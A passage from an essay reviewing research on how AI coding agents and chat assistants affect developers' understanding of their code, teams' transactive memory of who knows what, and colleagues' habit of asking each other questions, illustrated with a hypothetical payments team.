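A more radical objection is that the team may not need to understand the code at all, just as managers rely on staff whose work they can't do. This seems right for a prototype the team will throw away in a month. But a manager can normally ask somebody who understands the work, and with agent-written code there may be no such person.

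Having an agent rewrite a system may not clear the team's debt. If the agent does all of the solving, the team may just get a second program it doesn't understand. Storey suggests having an agent reimplement a feature, with different tests or design elements, as a way to rebuild understanding. Naur also preferred rewriting a program to reviving it, but his reason was that the new team would solve the problem for itself.

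### A trial with fifty-two developers

Nobody has an established way to measure a team's cognitive debt. Storey's warning signs, such as reluctance to change the code and slow progress by newcomers, could have other causes. Researchers have instead tested individuals. The best-known test is reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), which came out of a research fellowship at Anthropic, the maker of the AI system Claude.

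They recruited 52 developers who used Python at least once a week and had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They randomly assigned half of them an AI assistant in a chat window. The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, had access to the developer's code, and would write a complete, correct answer if asked. The other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two small programming tasks, then took a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI. In the first pilot, 35% of the people who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway, so the researchers eventually changed recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings.

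The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic. Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.010) and fairly large, at about three-quarters of a standard deviation. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

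The problem doesn't seem limited to beginners. The group without AI did better on average at every level of experience, and more than half of the participants had been coding for seven years or longer, though Anthropic describes them as "mostly junior".

The gap was widest on questions about finding faults. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI made more mistakes (a median of three, compared with one for those using AI) and had to fix them. Some of these mistakes came from misunderstanding Trio, such as starting an operation and never waiting for its result. Fixing such a mistake teaches a developer something about how the library works.

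Averages hide large differences within the AI group. The researchers watched the recordings and sorted most of its members by how they had used the assistant:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a little at first, then handed everything over | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
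| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had it write the code, then questioned it | 2 | 86% | 24 |

The seven who asked only about concepts scored about as well as people without AI. But these groups are tiny, and the participants chose how to work. More curious or more able developers may have chosen to ask about concepts, and would have scored well anyway. Anthropic doesn't claim that these ways of working caused the differences in scores.

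In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, software engineer Sean Goedecke accepts that people learn less from a task they hand over to AI, but points out that they may also complete more tasks. If they learn three-quarters as much from each task, they would need to do a third more tasks to learn the same amount overall. The average saving of two minutes in this trial wouldn't free enough time for that, though a modern agent on familiar work might. He also notes that employers pay engineers to deliver working software, and that doctors already set aside time to study. Engineers might have to set aside time to study their own code.

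Participants in the trial worked alone on a prepared exercise for about an hour, so it can't show how a team's knowledge changes over a year. It tested knowledge of a library, which is only a small part of what Naur meant by a theory. Nobody asked participants why a system was designed the way it was. A real team also needs only some of its members to understand each part, and one colleague who knows Trio well could make up for several who don't, if they ask her. The loss could also be worse than the quiz suggests if the person who handed a task to an agent is the only one who dealt with that code. The trial also had no group that got help from a human, and a developer whose colleague simply dictated the answer might have done just as badly.

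### Later experiments, including one with an agent

Shen and Tamkin expected agents to harm learning more than chat assistants do, because agents leave the user less to do. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent with 54 computer science students, who built a web version of a game like noughts and crosses. Half had an agent that edited their files directly. The other half had a chatbot that gave only short generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Neither group knew they would later be asked about their code.

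The agent users built more accurate games in less time, but understood them much less well (by more than 0.8 standard deviations). Those who pasted in prompts or accepted every edit automatically tended to do worst. Everyone then had to extend their game without the agent. The agent users did slightly better, but only because they started from more complete programs. After adjusting for that, Balepur and colleagues found that they did worse.

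Half of the questions tested memory, such as which of two equivalent snippets was in the student's code, and people are likely to remember code better if they typed it. The agent users also did worse at explaining what a piece of code was for. The only type of question with no clear gap was about how the website would behave if a given piece of code changed. That type is probably the closest of the four to Naur's third ability. So the experiment gives good evidence that agent users knew their code less well, but weaker evidence that they had lost the part Naur cared about most.

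Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) found a smaller difference in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, which compared each participant's results on two programs. The 35 participants, who included students, academics and professional developers, wrote one short program unaided and another with an AI chat. The researchers then planted small faults in both. On average, participants found 11% more of the faults in the program they had written unaided, and took 20% less time. Comprehension was significantly worse among those who relied heavily on the chat and engaged little with the task.

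Other results are weaker still. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment by Qiao and colleagues in which Copilot helped 15 people work faster on an existing program but didn't improve their understanding of it. They also cite one by Alakmeh and colleagues that found no major difference in comprehension among 21 people. Samples that small could easily miss a real effect. Overall, the experiments suggest that people usually understand code less well when AI has written it, but how much less depends heavily on what they do while the AI is working.

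Evidence over longer periods is harder to interpret. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site where programmers practise for contests, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower growth in skill among ordinary users, but not among those linked to the rosters of two elite competitions. The elite users may have practised with AI in a way that helped them learn, or people who were already struggling may have turned to AI more. LeadDev reports that one company's survey of its former interns also points to slower growth since AI arrived.

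AI use may also change whether people think of the code as theirs. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who had used ChatGPT regarded an average of 45% of the code they submitted as their own, compared with 81% for students who hadn't. On a team, this could matter when something breaks and someone has to volunteer to explain it.

None of these experiments used the agents that engineers had by late 2026. Balepur's agent ran on GPT-4.1, a model from early 2025, and Oertel's participants chatted with a fairly small open model. A stronger agent makes fewer mistakes, so its user has fewer reasons to read the code, but it can also explain the code better. It isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

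### Learning something while looking for something else

Before AI, an engineer with an error message would end up reading about more than the error. She might open a page about the wrong function and learn what that function did, or read two strangers' argument about which fix was safer. Researchers call this incidental learning, which means picking up knowledge while trying to do something else.

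Participants in *The Evolution of Information Seeking in Software Development* (2024) liked how quickly AI let them learn new technologies, but worried about gaps in what they learned, because it answered only the question they had asked. One said it gave an overview and "not the complete information we need". But much of what people read while searching was wrong, forgotten by the next day or, like Oskar's wiki page, out of date.

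Mehra, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Teach*, argue that incidental learning won't come back by itself and that designers will have to build it into the tools. They work at Accenture, a consultancy, and have made a prototype called SHIELD that runs alongside a coding agent:

1. The coding agent logs each change with its reasons, the alternatives it considered and how confident it was.
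2. SHIELD looks for ideas in the log that the developer may not know, using a record of what that developer seems to understand already.
3. If it finds one worth teaching, it puts a question in a queue for the developer to answer whenever she likes.
4. If her answer reveals a gap, it offers a short lesson and later checks whether she has understood it.

In one example, an agent replaces the fixed delay before a program retries a failed message with a delay that grows each time and varies slightly at random. SHIELD prompts the developer to explain the idea behind the change.

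Nobody has yet tested whether developers learn anything from it. Mehra and colleagues have shown it to people at Accenture, who gave promising feedback, and they plan user studies. Developers might ignore the queue when they are busy.

The design also seems better suited to general programming knowledge than to the theory of a particular system. SHIELD's criteria include whether an idea will be useful elsewhere, and the story of the double charges mostly won't be. That story isn't in the agent's log anyway. Each lesson also stays close to the change the agent just made, whereas incidental learning was often about something next to the problem. Still, a developer who understands why programs vary their retry delays is better prepared to ask Gwen a good question about the bank.

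### Does anyone have to write the code?

SHIELD starts from the assumption that developers already know the ideas in any code they wrote. Much of the worry about agents rests on the same assumption, which has been tested surprisingly little. Oertel and colleagues went through a list of 95 experiments on code comprehension and found none that had measured how well participants understood their own code.

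Programmers do forget how their own code works. In the Tech Lead Journal interview, Storey recalls writing a visualisation tool, leaving it for three months while she taught a course, and being unable to remember how it worked when she returned. Long before AI could write code, developers also copied answers from Stack Overflow without understanding them. So measures of knowledge loss based on who wrote which lines may count people as having knowledge they have lost or never had.

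Typing the code doesn't seem to help, either. Some people in Shen and Tamkin's trial retyped the assistant's code by hand, and they did no better on the quiz than those who pasted it. The people who let the assistant write the code and then asked it questions had the highest average score, but there were only two of them, too few to prove much.

Naur believed newcomers could acquire the theory of a program they hadn't written by working closely with people who already had it. He compared this to learning a musical instrument. The experts on his industrial system spent their time installing it and tracing its faults, so reading, questioning and repairing a program can evidently build a theory too. But he thought newcomers had to do the relevant work themselves, with guidance, not just read about it.

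Writing code forces a programmer to make decisions and find out which ones were wrong. A programmer writing a function that contacts a bank has to decide what happens if the bank doesn't respond, but a reviewer can approve the function without thinking about that case. Some developers Chen and colleagues interviewed at BNY Mellon said there was "nothing like doing it yourself", and felt that deep knowledge of the code helped them fix production problems faster. So a team that stops writing code needs another way to make those decisions, or at least to work through them.

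Even an expert may need prompting to record the reasoning behind her code. *Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026) describes a prototype in which developers write guided explanations of their own system, linking its goals and design decisions to the code. AI suggests what needs explaining, but people normally write the explanations. One evening Storey made more than 20 commits with AI's help and recorded none of the reasoning. The next day the tool flagged that one of her new decisions contradicted a design record she had left in place. She didn't write the explanation until some days later and found it tedious, but says it helped her pick up the work again weeks later. She hasn't yet tested whether it helps anyone else.

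The payments team could get some of the same benefit without a tool. Before approving the agent's change to the deployment script, Farid could ask Oskar what would happen if the pause were thirty seconds instead of ninety. Oskar couldn't answer from the code, so he would have to find Gwen. That might take twenty minutes, which is worth it for a script that can charge customers twice. But the team can't spend twenty minutes on every change if its agents open thirty pull requests a day, so it would have to choose which parts of the system its members need to understand.

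## Knowing who knows what: transactive memory in teams

If a team's members can't all understand every part of the system, they must divide that understanding among themselves. On the payments team, Gwen knows the bank connection and Farid knows the deployment tool. The others can know fairly little about either as long as they know whom to ask. The psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed the idea of transactive memory in 1985 to describe this arrangement, which he first studied in couples. A husband, for instance, may rely on his wife to remember a relative's birthday. "You just have to remember who knows it," Wegner said in Harvard Magazine's *Daniel Wegner finds that access to information online changes memory function*.

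### How the directory forms

Wegner took his model from computing. Computers with separate memories can share what they hold if each one keeps a directory, a short record of what the others contain. People can't read each other's memories either, so each person learns in outline what the others know in detail. Wegner, Raymond and Erber (1991), in *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships*, describe four ways in which people fill in this directory. They had couples in mind, but each has an obvious counterpart at work:

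- People start with guesses based on what sort of person someone is. A team will assume that a new database engineer knows about databases.
- Somebody agrees to take a subject on. Gwen said years ago that she would deal with the bank, and colleagues have passed her the bank's messages ever since.
- People notice who is better at something. Oskar watches Farid find the important line in a log within seconds.
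- People assume that whoever met some information first, spent longest on it or handled it most recently knows the most about it. Engineers do this when they look through the commit history to see who last changed a file.

The first of these works even for strangers. The others need some contact with a colleague, or at least some trace of their recent work, and they let people correct their first guesses.

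Wegner later named three processes that a group's memory depends on: updating the directory, allocating new information and coordinating retrieval. Suppose Farid receives an email from the bank saying that it will replace its security certificate in March. He reads one paragraph and forwards it to Gwen. He has allocated the information to the person best able to understand it, and he can now forget it. In March some payments fail. Oskar doesn't know who deals with certificates, but he knows that Farid usually knows whom to ask, and Farid sends him to Gwen. Retrieval took two steps because Oskar's directory was incomplete. He then updates it by adding Gwen as the person who deals with certificates. If she had told him that she had handed certificates over to someone else, both men would have corrected their directories.

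These processes also make people more specialised. Gwen gets all the news about the bank, so she learns more about it, and colleagues then send her even more. Lewis and Herndon (2011), in *Transactive Memory Systems*, add that a group can produce knowledge that none of its members had before. When Oskar's deployment failed, somebody had to combine Gwen's knowledge of the pause with Farid's knowledge of the tool to see that the pause that protected customers was also using up the time limit.

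Wegner and colleagues tested the theory on 59 couples who had been dating for at least three months. They kept some couples together and paired the other participants with opposite-sex strangers from other couples. Each pair had eight minutes to study 64 facts on seven subjects, such as food, history and television. Partners weren't allowed to talk, but they expected to take a test together. The researchers then tested them separately and counted every fact that at least one partner remembered.

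The couples remembered 31.4 facts on average and the strangers 27.6. The couples had apparently divided up the material without discussing it, each partner leaving some subjects to the other. On a questionnaire, the couples agreed about which partner was the expert for 5.5 of the seven subjects, and the strangers agreed for 4.0. Guessing would have produced agreement for 3.5.

For half of the pairs, the researchers assigned each person subjects to remember. This seemed to help the strangers slightly, who remembered 30.1 facts, but the couples remembered only 23.8, well below the couples left alone. Wegner and colleagues think the new division interfered with the one the couples already had. The couples' original advantage over strangers was only just statistically significant, but the reversal was much clearer (p < 0.005). Dating students memorising trivia are very different from an engineering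 team, but the experiment suggests that people can use a directory without discussing it or perhaps even noticing it. If so, a team could easily damage one by accident.

### When it is enough for one person to know

Psychologists also study shared mental models, in which the members of a group understand their task in the same way. The payments team needs a shared model of how to undo a bad deployment, because whoever is on call may have to do it alone. In transactive memory, by contrast, each piece of knowledge usually belongs to only one or two people, and the whole team shares a directory of who knows what.

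Researchers often shorten the definition to "a shared understanding of who knows what". Lewis and Herndon object that this is incomplete. Six engineers could agree about who knows what even if none of them knew much. A transactive memory also needs members who know different things and keep passing information to one another.

On Wegner's account, a team can be healthy even if five of its six members couldn't explain the bank connection, so those gaps alone don't count as knowledge erosion. Storey's idea of cognitive debt could be read as a stricter standard, under which everybody must keep up with everything the agents write. Storey's students were in trouble by either standard, because they also lacked a directory of who knew what. The drawback of dividing knowledge is a low truck factor. This is the smallest number of developers whose departure would leave a project in serious trouble,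 and for the bank connection it is one.

A transactive memory also needs upkeep, mostly through conversation. In *Communication in Transactive Memory Systems*, Yan, Hollingshead and colleagues (2021) reviewed 64 studies and concluded that groups form a transactive memory by communicating about expertise. In *Knowledge and performance in knowledge-worker teams*, Lewis (2004) studied 64 teams of business students working as consultants. Teams whose members already knew each other and communicated more tended to develop a stronger transactive memory. So if engineers ask an agent the questions they used to ask each other, their knowledge of who knows what could suffer even if the agent answers every question correctly.

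### Radios, questionnaires and software teams

*Group Versus Individual Training and Group Performance* (Liang, Moreland and Argote, 1995) reports the founding experiment on work groups. The researchers taught people to assemble a transistor radio, some in groups and others individually. A week later, those who had trained together worked in the same groups of three, and those who had trained alone were put into new groups of three. Each group had to recall the procedure and then build a radio. The groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and built better radios.

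To find out why, Liang and colleagues analysed videotapes of the groups at work. They looked for signs that members were remembering different parts of the job, working together smoothly and trusting each other's knowledge of radios. They concluded that training together had helped mainly by giving the groups a transactive memory, but they inferred this from the signs and didn't measure what members believed about one another. The people who had trained alone were also new to their group, so the comparison can't separate the effect of training together from that of familiarity. The researchers examined other social and cognitive explanations on the tapes, which makes familiarity alone a less likely cause but doesn't rule it out.

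Six engineers who each learn part of a system in private, with an agent as their tutor, are a little like the people who trained alone to build the radio. They may all know how to do the work but not who is good at which part, and they might discover this only when they have to work together. Engineers on real teams do have other chances to learn who is good at what, such as code review and the morning meeting.

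Because few researchers can videotape a company's teams for months, Lewis (2003) turned the same three signs into a 15-item questionnaire in *Measuring transactive memory systems in the field*. It measures specialisation (members know different things), credibility (they rely on each other's knowledge) and coordination (they combine that knowledge without much confusion). Lewis tested it on 124 laboratory teams, 64 student consulting teams and 27 teams from technology companies.

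Lewis and Herndon warn that a high score on one part means little without the other two. A team can be well coordinated because it has a strict plan or a firm boss, even if its members have no idea what their colleagues know. A team whose agents manage every handover might look well coordinated for a similar reason. The warning applies to the survey of AI users described below, which measured specialisation and coordination but not credibility.

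*Coordinating Expertise in Software Development Teams* (Faraj and Sproull, 2000) provides the evidence closest to the payments team. Faraj and Sproull studied 69 software teams and distinguished having expertise from coordinating it, which means knowing where the expertise is, recognising where the team needs it, and getting it there. Teams that coordinated their expertise better performed better. The relationship was strong, and it held after accounting for how much expertise the team had and how well it handled administrative coordination.

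Faraj and Sproull looked at each team only once, so some of the relationship may exist because a team that is doing well probably has more time to talk. Their study is also more than 25 years old. At the time, a developer who couldn't find the right colleague had few alternatives. An agent can now answer many of the questions that colleague would have answered, which may have made the directory less important.

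### The specialist whose subject moved on

Suppose that Lena, another of the six engineers, has looked after refunds for five years. In January the team starts giving refund tickets to a coding agent. Whichever engineers are free write the instructions and review the results. Lena is rarely one of them because she is busy with gift cards. By September the agent has rewritten most of the refund code. It has moved the check that prevents the shop from paying a refund twice, which used to run just before the money went out and now runs when a customer's request comes in. The new design is tidy and passes every test.

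One Saturday, refunds stop going out. Oskar, who is on call, phones Lena because everyone knows she is the refunds person. She tells him to put the stuck refunds back in the queue and restart the service. For five years that was safe, because the check would catch any refund that had already gone through. Some of the stuck refunds have already reached the bank, and several hundred customers get their money twice.

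Lena is still on the team and remembers the refund code very well as it was in January. The team's directory still points people to her, but it has been wrong for months, and no one, including Lena, has noticed.

The error stayed hidden because people test a directory entry only by using it. Before the team had agents, a colleague with a refund ticket would have taken a question to Lena most weeks. Eventually he would have asked about code she didn't recognise, and she would have said so. That would have been slightly embarrassing, but nobody would have lost money. Once the agent was answering those questions, nobody consulted Lena for months, until Oskar did during an incident, when he had little time to doubt what she told him.

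*Transactive Memory Systems in Organizations* distinguishes the accuracy of people's beliefs about each other's expertise from how widely the group shares them. All six engineers would have wrongly named Lena as the expert on refunds, so asking the team who its experts are wouldn't have exposed the problem.

Teams' directories of who knows what could become outdated long before AI. Lewis and Herndon describe a 2007 laboratory study in which groups developed a transactive memory and then had one member replaced. These groups tended to keep the old division of knowledge, so they did worse at an assembly task. Other groups also had a member replaced, but a coach told them to stop and think about what the group now knew. They overcame the difficulty and even did better than groups whose membership hadn't changed. If that holds for engineers, a team could repair much of its directory in a one-hour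 meeting.

The groups in that study could see that a new person had arrived, but the payments team had no such reminder. Also, when an engineer gradually stopped working on a subject in the past, it was usually because somebody else had taken it over, so colleagues could eventually find the right person to ask. There may be no such person for the refund code, because five people have each given the agent a few instructions and none of them could explain the whole. A meeting would at least reveal this, and then somebody could spend a few days learning the code.

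Oskar arguably phoned the wrong expert. If he had asked the agent whether restarting was safe, it might have read the code and found that the check had moved. An agent will often be a better source than a colleague with an old picture of the code, at least for questions the code can answer, and some researchers would count the agent as a member of the team's memory. But Oskar had no reason to check what Lena said. The wrong entry in the directory did more harm here than a missing one, because a gap would have made him look for himself.

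Lewis and Herndon also predict that groups build transactive memory mostly while generating ideas and solving problems, because that is when people learn what their colleagues are good at. They expect groups to depend on it most when carrying out coordinated action, as surgical teams and air traffic control crews do. Handling an outage is partly this kind of work. If they are right, agents could take over much of the work that builds transactive memory, while people would still need it in emergencies. Lewis and Herndon offered these predictions as propositions for others to test, long before coding agents existed.

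### A survey in which AI users consulted each other more

The most direct survey evidence on transactive memory and AI suggests the opposite of the assumption in Lena's story that engineers who turn to AI turn less to each other, at least for people who use AI with some care. For *When AI Joins the Team!*, Annunziata, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) surveyed 152 software professionals in 28 countries who all used AI tools at work. They asked how respondents worked with AI, how often they interacted with colleagues, and whether their team had various social problems, including knowledge fragmentation, in which information stays with a few people or within subgroups.

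Annunziata and colleagues analysed the answers with structural equation models. This method measures something that can't be observed directly, such as how fragmented a team's knowledge is, by what the answers to several related questions have in common. It then estimates how strongly such things are related. The researchers built five models, one for each social problem. Each estimates three links: between AI use and contact with colleagues, between that contact and the problem, and directly between AI use and the problem.

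In the last two columns of the table, a negative number means less of the problem. In the first three models, which concern specialised knowledge, "contact" means consulting colleagues and sharing knowledge with them. In the last two models, "contact" means communicating to coordinate the work, and "AI use" means using AI to coordinate it.

| Problem in the team | AI use and contact | Contact and the problem | AI use and the problem |
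|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge fragmentation | 0.252 (p = 0.014) | −0.235 (p = 0.029) | −0.155 (p = 0.231) |
| Mismatched expertise and working cultures | 0.259 (p = 0.009) | −0.234 (p = 0.015) | −0.075 (p = 0.594) |
| Incomplete or badly recorded information | 0.253 (p = 0.005) | −0.089 (p = 0.494) | −0.194 (p = 0.069) |
| Fragmented communication | −0.115 (p = 0.463) | −0.392 (p = 0.001) | −0.406 (p = 0.001) |
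| Slow or half-hearted discussion | 0.041 (p = 0.730) | −0.274 (p < 0.001) | −0.212 (p = 0.020) |

The numbers are standardised, so the 0.252 in the first row means that people who scored one standard deviation higher on the AI measure reported about a quarter of a standard deviation more consultation with colleagues. People who consulted more also reported less fragmented knowledge. Under the simplest version of the erosion argument, AI and colleagues are rival sources of answers, so the number in the first row would be negative.

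Annunziata and colleagues explain the result with Wegner's theory. A developer who knows what the AI is bad at also knows what she still has to ask a person. Some of the respondents' comments fit this. One wrote that "the questions that arise end up being more specific" because AI deals with the general ones. On the payments team, Oskar would let the agent explain the error message and then ask Gwen about the pause, because he realises that the agent has no information about what the bank used to do.

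This is a plausible account of good practice, but it depends on what the AI measure captured. Annunziata and colleagues often call it "adoption", but in the first three models it captured discernment, meaning whether people knew which tasks to give the AI and where their own knowledge went further than the tool's. Someone who hands everything to an agent all day could score low. The result is therefore compatible with careless AI use reducing consultation, and it doesn't show what happens as people use AI more. The study also had no non-users for comparison, and nearly everyone in the sample used AI at least about half the time.

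The survey also took place only once, so it compared people with each other and not with their own past. Suppose that Farid and Oskar each asked colleagues ten questions a week before they had AI. Farid, who uses it carefully, now asks six, and Oskar, who doesn't, asks three. A survey taken today would show that careful AI use goes with more questions, even though both men ask far fewer than before. Some respondents described such a fall, and one wrote that "most of us reach for the AI first before a teammate". Annunziata and colleagues point out that these people were a minority and that others reported as much contact as before, or more. They also accept that a pattern across 152 people is different from one person's experience of change, which is a good reason not to treat the pattern as evidence that the change isn't happening.

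A third factor could also explain both answers. A friendly, well-run team might teach its members to use AI sensibly and also make it easy to ask questions. Annunziata and colleagues acknowledge this and add that teams that communicate well may find it easier to adopt AI.

The scales themselves were weak. In the knowledge fragmentation model, Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer a scale's questions, was 0.40 for the consultation scale and 0.38 for the AI scale. Researchers usually want at least 0.70. Annunziata and colleagues reply that alpha is too low a estimate for scales with only three questions, and they rely instead on composite reliability, which is 0.71 for both. Noisy answers tend to hide a relationship more often than they create one, so the low alphas aren't a reason to dismiss the 0.252, but they make it hard to say what it measures. The consultation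 scale covers asking for technical support, working across functions and dealing with colleagues from different backgrounds, and only the first clearly involves finding out what a colleague knows.

The study also didn't establish the whole chain from AI use through consultation to less fragmented knowledge. The chain's estimated strength is the product of its two links, 0.252 × −0.235, or about −0.06, which is very small and not statistically significant (p = 0.121). Annunziata and colleagues still write in places that the relationship is "entirely mediated" by contact between colleagues, but the figures don't support so strong a claim. The AI measure accounted for only about 6% of the variation in how much people consulted each other.

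People who had worked AI into how they coordinate reported clearly less fragmented communication, the largest effect of AI use in the study. Respondents mentioned using it to summarise meetings and write down technical decisions. Annunziata and colleagues say they can't rule out that the source of the respondents affected these findings. Two-thirds of the sample came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Those respondents reported somewhat more use of AI for coordination, and about 17% of them rushed through the questionnaire, compared with 3% of the people recruited through LinkedIn and professional networks.

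The survey suggests that AI use and consultation can go together, contrary to what much of the argument assumes. It offers little help with a case like Lena's, since nobody asked whether respondents were consulting the right people. The payments team would have scored well on consultation if its members had talked to each other often but never about refunds.

Researchers can check a directory more directly. *Transactive memory in organizational groups* (2003) examined established groups and measured, among other things, how far members agreed about each other's expertise and how accurate they were. Researchers could do the same in teams that use agents by asking each engineer privately whom they would go to about refunds, then asking the person named to explain how the refund code works today. Lena would have failed that test in September, several weeks before the customers were refunded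 twice.

Annunziata and colleagues would like AI tools to help with the directory by showing, next to an answer, which colleague has worked on the same file or problem. An engineer could then use the AI without losing sight of the people who know more. But if the tool took names from the commit history, it might well send people to Oskar, whose name is on most of the recent refund changes because he gave the agent its instructions. He has never read the code, and it would be useful for his colleagues to learn that before the next outage.

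## Asking a colleague: what a question passes on besides its answer

Of all the contact between colleagues, AI most directly replaces everyday questions, like the ones that would have exposed Lena's outdated knowledge of refunds. Help-seeking means asking a colleague for help with a problem at work. Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, add that it is discretionary, meaning that the person with the problem decides whether to ask. So a team can lose the habit without anyone discouraging it, because its members have found something more convenient.

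### What it costs to ask

To get Farid's help, Oskar has to wait until Farid is free and explain the problem. He also has to admit that he can't solve it alone, which may make him look less competent, and afterwards he owes Farid a favour. Researchers call weighing these drawbacks against the likely help the "help-seeker's dilemma". Helping also takes Farid's time and attention, and a helper whom everybody asks can end up exhausted.

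People can ask an AI system a question without being judged by it or owing it a favour. Quartz reports that in 2025 Microsoft asked 31,000 workers in 31 countries why they turned to AI. Of these, 17% cited fear of judgement and 16% wanted to avoid the friction of dealing with a colleague, so embarrassment can't be the main reason for most people.

How hard it feels to ask also depends on what colleagues consider normal. Chow and colleagues cite research by Cleavenger and others in which a workplace's norms about helping affected how much people asked for help more than the task or their self-esteem did. AI may be changing those norms. The economist Thomas Weinandy says in Axios' *AI is making the workplace lonelier* that he now feels "a little annoyed" when somebody asks him something a quick search could have answered. If Farid starts to feel that way, Oskar will probably notice and may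 stop asking, even if he would rather talk to a person.

### What passes along with the answer

Suppose Oskar asks Farid how to export a week's failed payments from the database. Farid asks what he wants them for, and Oskar says the finance department needs a list. Farid remembers that Lena built finance a report for this last year, so Oskar doesn't need an export. The person in finance who used the report has since left, and her successor has never heard of it.

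A coding agent would probably have written a correct export within a minute, and finance would have had its list. But the conversation with Farid did several other things:

- Oskar learned that Lena knows about finance's reports.
- Farid learned that the finance department had lost track of the report. If two more people ask him about it, he will know that the team needs to explain it better.
- Farid also tested his own knowledge. If the report no longer works, Oskar will come back and tell him.
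- Anyone nearby could listen. If Oskar had asked in the team's chat channel, four other people could have learned about the report without asking anything.

Many questions pass on much less than this. Nobody overhears a private message, and a colleague who replies with only a link teaches the asker very little. An agent could also have asked Oskar what the list was for. A company could collect the questions its engineers ask AI and use them to find the confusing parts of the system more reliably than Farid could from memory. But unless somebody sets that up, Farid never learns that Oskar was confused.

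Networks of colleagues seem to matter for good work. Chow and colleagues recount a 1986 study of Bell Labs, the American research laboratory, in which Kelley and Caplan looked for what distinguished its star performers. They found that the stars had deliberately built networks of colleagues with whom they exchanged help and ideas, though they had expected the difference to be greater mental ability. Being a star may also explain some of the networks, since people are usually happy to help a star.

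### What Anthropic's engineers reported

For *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Claude had become the first place people took questions they used to ask colleagues. One employee reported asking "way more questions" than before but sending 80–90% of them to Claude. Another said they depended on the team 80% less, but called the remaining 20% crucial and still talked to people about it.

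About half said their team collaborated as before. Among the others, some were relieved to take up less of their colleagues' time, and some missed the contact. One disliked how often people now answered a question with "have you asked Claude?", which suggests that parts of the company already expected people to ask Claude first.

A senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues came with fewer questions, but thought they "definitely get their questions answered more effectively and learn faster". This observation is useful because the engineer had no obvious reason to overstate the benefits of the new arrangement. But the engineer also hears less from the juniors now, and so has less evidence of how well they are learning.

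The sample wasn't random. Posts in the company's chat channels brought in 68 of the responses, and the other 64 came from 207 people the researchers messaged directly. The interviewees were the first 53 to respond. Anthropic acknowledges that people with strong opinions were probably more likely to take part, and that staff may have been too positive because their answers weren't anonymous. Employees of the company that makes Claude are also unlikely to be typical. But they were using models from the first half of 2025, and engineers can take much harder questions to the models of late 2026.

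A far larger survey supports the same conclusion. MyIQ, a company that runs intelligence tests and cognitive training, asked more than 22,000 employees in ten regions about their habits in June and July 2026. According to FM magazine's *Employees increasingly consult AI, not coworkers*, 74% of regular AI users now ask a chatbot questions they would once have asked a colleague. The result most relevant to transactive memory is that 46% felt they knew less about how their colleagues think and approach problems. But respondents were relying on memory to compare the present with the past, and MyIQ itself warns that its findings don't show that AI caused the change. We also can't tell from the 74% figure how many questions each person redirected, which could be one a month or nearly all.

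### Sixty questions a week

If a whole team behaved like the Anthropic employee who sent 80–90% of questions to Claude, colleagues could ask each other far fewer questions. For a rough estimate, suppose the six members of the payments team ask each other 60 questions a week. That averages ten per person, or two to each colleague. Then the team adopts AI, the total number of questions doubles to 120, and 85% of them go to the AI. That leaves 18 for colleagues, so each person asks each colleague an average of 0.6 questions a week, down from two.

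| What happens | Questions to colleagues each week | Per ordered pair |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 60 | 2.0 |
| Questions double and 50% go to AI | 60 | 2.0 |
| Questions double and 80% go to AI | 24 | 0.8 |
| Questions double and 85% go to AI | 18 | 0.6 |
| Questions double and 90% go to AI | 12 | 0.4 |
| Questions stay at 60 and 85% go to AI | 9 | 0.3 |
| Three people double their questions and send 85% to AI; three change nothing | 39 | 1.3 |

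The drop in questions to colleagues depends mostly on the share that goes to AI. If that share is 85%, the team would have to ask 400 questions a week, nearly seven times as many as before, for colleagues to still get 60. If questions are spread at random, about four of the 30 pairs have no question in a typical week before AI, and about 16 have none once the average falls to 0.6 per pair. An outdated directory entry like Lena's could then last much longer before anyone came across it.

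The inputs are little better than guesses. The 85% is the middle of one person's estimate. That person gave no figure for the growth in questions, so the doubling is invented. The six people also probably wouldn't all change their habits equally. About half of Anthropic's staff reported no change in collaboration, which is closer to the last row of the table, where the fall is about a third.

Counting questions may also exaggerate the loss. Someone who sends an AI five short prompts about one error has asked five questions, but might have covered them all in one conversation with Farid. Questions to colleagues also aren't spread evenly. If most of them used to go to Gwen, the team could lose two-thirds of its questions and still have plenty of contact with the person who knows most. If it lost only the few that went to Lena, the count would barely change, but nobody would be asking her anything.

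### An experiment with imagined tasks

Surveys can't easily separate the effect of AI from other changes at work. Chow and colleagues tried to do so with a vignette experiment, in which people read short invented scenarios and report what they would do. They recruited 248 American knowledge workers who used AI at work at least a few times a week and did not distrust it. Of these, 17% worked in software development.

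Each participant imagined preparing for a presentation due the same day. In each scenario they had done one of four tasks, either alone or with AI. The tasks were getting reassurance about their own view of a project, brainstorming, checking work, and looking up information. Participants then rated on a five-point scale whether they would value a named colleague's feedback on the task, seek it, and use it, and the researchers averaged the three ratings. Most people judged eight scenarios with AI and two without, which produced 2,444 usable evaluations.

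Intended help-seeking was 0.24 points lower on average when AI had helped with the task. The size of the fall varied:

| Task | Fall in intended help-seeking with AI | p |
|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | 0.41 | < 0.001 |
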